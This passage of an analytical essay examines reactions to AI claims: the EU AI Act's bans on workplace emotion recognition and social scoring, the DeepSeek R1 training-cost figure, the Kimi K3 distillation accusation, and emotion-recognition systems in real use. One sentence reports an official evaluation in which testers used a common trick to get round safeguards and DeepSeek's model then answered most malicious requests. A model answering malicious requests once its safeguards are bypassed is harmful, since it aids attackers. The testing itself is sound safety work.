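The European Union has dealt differently with doubtful claims about reading minds, by restricting how anyone may use the technology. The AI Act of 2024 bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical and safety uses. Since August 2025, a company that breaks the ban has risked a fine of up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

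The European Commission's guidelines, published in February 2025, limit the ban to systems that use biometric data, such as a person's face, voice or gait, so it doesn't cover software that looks for anger in the wording of an email. The Act treats pain and tiredness as physical states, not emotions, so a camera that warns a drowsy lorry driver is legal. A call centre may not use voice analysis to track its employees' anger, but the guidelines say the ban doesn't stop it from tracking its customers'. The ban also protects job applicants. The safety exception is narrow, and an employer can't use it to justify measuring everyone's general stress.

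The scientific reason for the ban in the Act's preamble is that such systems have limited reliability, lack specificity and may not generalise. Barrett and colleagues had identified almost exactly these shortcomings in the research on faces in 2019. The preamble adds that employees and pupils have much less power than the people watching them. For example, a pupil who objects to a classroom camera usually can't switch classrooms.

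The second reason is more durable. If software could read emotions accurately, the scientific objection would disappear, but employers would know even more about what employees would rather keep private. The scientific reason also fits the exceptions badly, because a system that can't tell fear from concentration in an office won't do it in a hospital either, though medical devices must pass other tests before doctors can use them.

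Judged by the rule, the ban is a sensible response to weak evidence, because employers lose only a tool that nobody has shown to be worth much. The Commission must also consider every year whether the list of banned practices needs changing, though changing it would take new legislation.

Outside work and education, the Act allows emotion recognition but classes it as high-risk, which requires measures such as documentation and human oversight. Police and border agencies can therefore still use it, which many civil-liberties groups opposed. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules to as late as December 2027. The proposal did not change the ban, which was still in force in late 2026.

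### Social scoring and the Chinese system

The same Act bans social scoring, and a mistaken belief about China may have influenced the ban. In 2014 the Chinese government published a plan to build a "social credit system" by 2020. Many foreign accounts described the system as a single score for each citizen, calculated by AI from everything the person did. In 2018 US Vice President Mike Pence called it "an Orwellian system".

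No such national score existed. The system consisted mostly of blacklists and company records kept by different agencies. The best-known list names people who have failed to obey court judgments, often by not paying debts, and can stop them from buying plane tickets. Some cities tried their own scores. Rongcheng, on the east coast, started each resident with 1,000 points, and local officials added or deducted points for particular acts. Vincent Brussee, who studied the system at the Berlin research institute MERICS, found it fragmented and much less technologically advanced than foreigners supposed.

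The first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, seems aimed at the imagined system. It banned public authorities from scoring people's "trustworthiness" over time if the score led to bad treatment in an unrelated part of life. Trustworthiness is the central word in Chinese documents about social credit, and a ban that applied only to governments would make most sense if the main worry was a government. But the text doesn't mention China, and there were also examples in Europe. The Dutch government had resigned that January because its tax authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly by using a risk-scoring program that took nationality into account.

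The final version drops the word "trustworthiness" and also applies to companies. The Commission's guidelines give the example of a welfare agency that estimates fraud from irrelevant facts, such as the nationality of a claimant's spouse. The mistaken accounts probably helped put social scoring on the agenda and shape the first draft, but the final rule is useful even if no country ever builds the system people feared. The error did little damage because Europe responded with a general rule against a harmful practice. It would have been very expensive if Europe had instead spent billions on a scoring system to keep up with China.

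### DeepSeek and the $5.6 million figure

Claims about how strong a model is can cause fast and costly reactions. On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model called R1 with open weights. DeepSeek reported that R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and programming tests, which outsiders could check. On January 27, shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell by 17 percent, and the company lost about $590 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then.

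Much of the alarm concerned the $5.576 million training cost that DeepSeek had published a month earlier in its technical report on V3, the model on which it built R1. The figure assumed a rent of $2 an hour for 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips. Commentators compared it with the billions that American companies were spending on AI.

DeepSeek had stated plainly in its report that the figure covered only the final training run and left out earlier research and experiments. The figure also excluded salaries and, because it was based on an assumed rent, what DeepSeek had paid for its own chips. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, estimated that the company's servers had cost about $1.6 billion. That estimate may be too high, but it is the kind of number to compare with the American companies' total spending. The extra training that turned V3 into R1 cost only about $294,000,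 according to DeepSeek's later account.

The fair comparison was with the final training run of an American model. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that month that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. By that figure, V3 was several times cheaper to train than a model from the previous year, which is a real achievement but roughly in line with falling costs. Readers had reason to be careful with this figure too, because Amodei was arguing for tighter export controls and had an interest in playing down a rival.

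DeepSeek's claims were therefore mostly sound, but investors wrongly concluded from them that AI companies would need fewer expensive chips. Cheaper training also lets companies train better models and serve more customers, so demand for chips kept growing. In July 2025 Nvidia became the first company worth $4 trillion, and anyone who had sold in the panic and stayed out missed a large gain.

Governments mostly reacted to concerns about data handling rather than to DeepSeek's claims about V3's training cost. Italy's data protection authority blocked the DeepSeek app within days because it was not satisfied with the company's answers about personal data. Australia and Taiwan banned the app from government devices, and South Korea suspended new downloads for about two months. These measures cost little and were easy to reverse. They also made sense however much V3 had cost to train, because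 a chatbot can send an official's files to a foreign server regardless of how capable it is.

In September, an official American evaluation, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model did better than the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark, and it solved over 20 percent more tasks in software engineering and hacking. DeepSeek's models were also less secure. When the testers used a common trick to get round the safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

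The evaluation found that one American model cost 35 percent less on average than DeepSeek for similar performance, contradicting the popular belief that DeepSeek was the cheap option. This doesn't contradict the $5.6 million figure, which is for training the model rather than using it. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the evaluation showed DeepSeek "trailing far behind". DeepSeek solved most of the tasks its best rival could solve, so it wasn't obviously far behind, and Lutnick had good reason to choose the stronger phrase because his policy was American dominance.

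Lutnick's summary, that DeepSeek was "trailing far behind," also made the result sound more comforting than it was. An official who read only that would have missed that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000 percent since January. People were adopting a second-best model with weak safeguards because it was free to download and good enough.

### Kimi K3 and the accusation of theft

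The launch of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026 set off a fall in American technology shares that reminded reporters of DeepSeek, according to Semafor's *US says China's Moonshot stole from Anthropic* (2026). O'Brien reported that the technology analyst Patrick Moorhead called the response an "overreaction shockingly similar" to the one in 2025.

Some of the alarm came from choosing a measure that favored the Chinese model. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that the Chinese lag of six to eight months had shrunk to "a matter of weeks". *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) gives some support for this. On Artificial Analysis's index, K3 had beaten Claude Opus 4.8, which had been among the best models in the world just weeks before. On hacking, though, K3 was well behind, and even the next version lagged by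 about four months, which is longer than "weeks" but shorter than six to eight months.

On July 22, six days after the launch, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of copying from Anthropic through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Another official called the distillation "a heist". According to Calcalist, an Israeli business newspaper, Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had built an internal platform to collect outputs from American models on a large scale and kept changing its means of access to avoid detection. Kratsios also alleged that the company had acquired servers with restricted Nvidia chips and used similar servers in Thailand.

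*Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) points out that Kratsios presented no evidence that K3 contained anything from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. In *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026), several researchers call the accusation "political" or "reckless" and note that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. Fable 5 became public on July 1 and K3 launched on July 15, so Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, joked that the company must have trained a new frontier model in 15 days.

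Xian's reply is strong evidence against the claim that K3 was trained from scratch on Fable's answers, since nobody could train a model of that size that way in two weeks. But a company could add some of those answers in the last stage of training, or use earlier Claude models over many months. In February, Anthropic had already accused Moonshot and two other Chinese companies of the second kind of copying. The researchers' copyright argument concerns whether distillation is theft, not whether it happened. Distillation could still break the terms on which Anthropic sells access.

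China's Commerce Ministry rejected the accusation as baseless and argued that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The second argument has some basis. Anysphere, the San Francisco company behind the coding tool Cursor, has acknowledged that it based one of its main products on an earlier Kimi model. But that model was free for anyone to build on, whereas Anthropic had not published Fable's weights.

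Better evidence about distillation in general arrived in November. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reported that Z.ai, a Chinese rival of Moonshot, had missed its date for a new flagship model, partly because American companies had got better at preventing distillation. If safeguards against copying slowed Z.ai down, it was probably copying, which weakens the ministry's denial. But the source is anonymous and the report concerns Z.ai, not Moonshot, so the specific claim about Fable 5 and K3 remains unproven.

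The American government acted more carefully than it spoke. Schwartz reports in *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies' Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations* that the Commerce Department opened a formal investigation into whether Chinese companies were getting restricted chips, and that talks about adding Moonshot to the Entity List were still preliminary. Investigating first is right under the decision rule, because the answer would change the policy. If Moonshot trained K3 on smuggled or rented Nvidia chips, the export controls need better enforcement. If it used Chinese chips, stricter enforcement would achieve much less. But officials threatened sanctions in the same week, which made it harder to accept an investigation that found nothing.

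Sanctions would also have had a cost in the United States. According to the ministry's statement, nearly 200 American start-ups urged the government not to cut off their access to Chinese open models. The ministry had an obvious reason to mention the start-ups, but they had a real stake in the decision, since replacing a free model with a paid one can be expensive for a small company.

### The case against alarm

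People who worry about over-reaction argue that responding to an exaggerated threat creates a real one. If a government expands its programme because it believes a false claim, its rival responds, and the first government takes that response as proof that it was right. The missile gap and the Fifth Generation scare fit at least part of this account, since both led governments to spend heavily to counter threats much smaller than they looked.

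Race arguments can also weaken safety rules. The day after Kimi K3's release, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, used it to argue against both bans on new data centres and a proposal for federal agencies to approve models before release. "This is how you lose the AI race," he said (Axios, *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*, 2026).

Whether Sacks was right depends partly on the size of the gap. Suppose a review delays each new model by four weeks. If China is three weeks behind, the review uses up the whole lead. If China is four to seven months behind, it uses up about an eighth to a quarter of the lead. Even those fractions overstate the loss, because a company can keep working on its next model during the review. A government that mistakenly believed the gap was "weeks" could therefore give up a useful safety check for little gain.

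Events after DeepSeek and K3 support only part of this case. Investors over-reacted badly to DeepSeek, but governments mostly took small steps. The largest measure in 2026 was an American rule, in force since November 19, that requires licences for Chinese companies to use large amounts of advanced American computing power in other countries. The rule may prove costly, but it is not obviously an over-reaction to false claims, because Chinese models were getting stronger and computing power seems to matter for their development. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times.

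### The case against complacency

People who worry about under-reaction reply that a government that has wasted a billion dollars can stop spending, but some losses can't be undone. For example, a government can't recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded its weights, so it has to prepare before the release.

They can also point to experts who were too confident that a rival would fail. On September 20, 1949, the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union would most probably have its first atomic bomb in mid-1953. The Soviet Union had tested one three weeks earlier. In July 2026, SemiAnalysis wrote that Chinese laboratories were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier". Within days, Moonshot, a Chinese laboratory with about 300 employees, released K3. The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* reports that a Google DeepMind employee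 drew attention to SemiAnalysis's claim.

SemiAnalysis was partly right, however. K3 did trail the best American models, and the reported delays in November suggest that a shortage of computing power was a real limit. But a model that cannot reach the frontier can still be dangerous, for example by helping attackers break into a hospital with poor network security.

The evaluation of K3 shows how a government can avoid both errors. UK AISI and CAISI published their first results four days before Moonshot had promised to release the weights. Neither agency could have stopped the release, but network defenders learned from the results that K3 was weaker than the headlines suggested and stronger than earlier open models. A test like this costs very little compared with a hacked hospital, which under-reaction could allow, or a new weapons programme, which over-reaction could prompt.

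Dismissing a rival can also cause a later over-reaction. The Soviet bomb came as a shock partly because the CIA had not expected it for several more years, and in January 1950 President Truman ordered work on a hydrogen bomb. He might have done so anyway, but a government that expects a rival to make steady progress has less reason to panic when it does. In 2025 and 2026, someone who expected Chinese models to keep improving but stay several months behind would have found both DeepSeek's R1 and Kimi K3 fairly unsurprising.

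### Dismissing a machine that is already in use

The disputes about DeepSeek and Kimi concern models that work. Sceptics of emotion recognition can make a different mistake. They correctly conclude that a machine can't read feelings, then stop paying attention to it, even though someone may be using it to judge people.

The decision rule needs a second term to cover this:

expected harm = pL + uH

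Here u is the probability that someone is using the system on people, and H is the harm this does even if the scores are meaningless. If a classroom system has a 3 percent chance of working and would cause a loss of 20 if it did, the first term is 0.6. If there is a 50 percent chance that schools are using it, and being judged by a useless system does a harm of 3, the second term adds 1.5. The total is 2.1, so a response that prevents both harms and causes a loss of 1 is worthwhile, even though the system almost certainly doesn't work.

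ARTICLE 19, a free-expression organisation based in London, documented this use in a 2021 report, *Emotional Entanglement*. The report identified 27 companies whose emotion recognition technology was used in China, mainly in policing, schools and driving. Some of the companies trained police officers to use their products in interrogations. The report argued that the technology violates human rights even though it rests on discredited science, and called for a ban on its development, sale, export and import.

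Other journalists found similar uses the same year. Taigusys, a Shenzhen company, told The Guardian that its system was in about 300 prisons and detention centres and connected 60,000 cameras. A software engineer told the BBC that he had installed emotion-detecting cameras in police stations in Xinjiang, where the government had detained large numbers of Uyghurs. The cameras were supposed to detect anxiety, and he believed the police treated the result as a sign of guilt.

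These accounts also need checking. Taigusys benefits from looking popular, so its figures are weak evidence of how many prisons use the system. The engineer was anonymous, but he had less reason than Taigusys to invent his account and took some risk by talking. ARTICLE 19's evidence shows more clearly that a market exists than how often officials act on the scores. Still, it is far easier to confirm that cameras have been installed than that they can detect anxiety.

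Organisations outside China have also used such systems. In 2022 Hungary's data protection authority fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints, or roughly €700,000, for using software that analysed the emotions in recorded customer calls. The bank used the results to decide which unhappy customers to call back, without properly telling callers about the analysis or letting them object. In São Paulo, a metro operator put cameras in platform doors to record how passengers reacted to advertisements, until a court stopped it in 2018. Documents released in 2024 showed that Britain's Network Rail had used several stations to try out software that guessed passengers' age, sex and emotions.

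The Hungarian authority could act without settling how accurate the software was, because the bank had broken the law either way. This helps regulators, who might otherwise spend years arguing with a vendor about benchmarks. But evidence about accuracy still helps the people being judged, because an applicant or a suspect can challenge a score far more easily if a court knows that such scores are often wrong.

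Even a small error rate adds up when a system monitors people all day. Suppose a classroom camera checks each pupil every 30 seconds and wrongly records inattention in 1 percent of checks. In a 40-minute lesson with 40 pupils, it makes 3,200 checks. If everyone is paying attention, about 32 of them produce false records. With six such lessons a day, the school would collect almost 1,000 false records a week about one class. A teacher might ignore most of them, but the camera would keep flagging a pupil whose face looks bored at rest.
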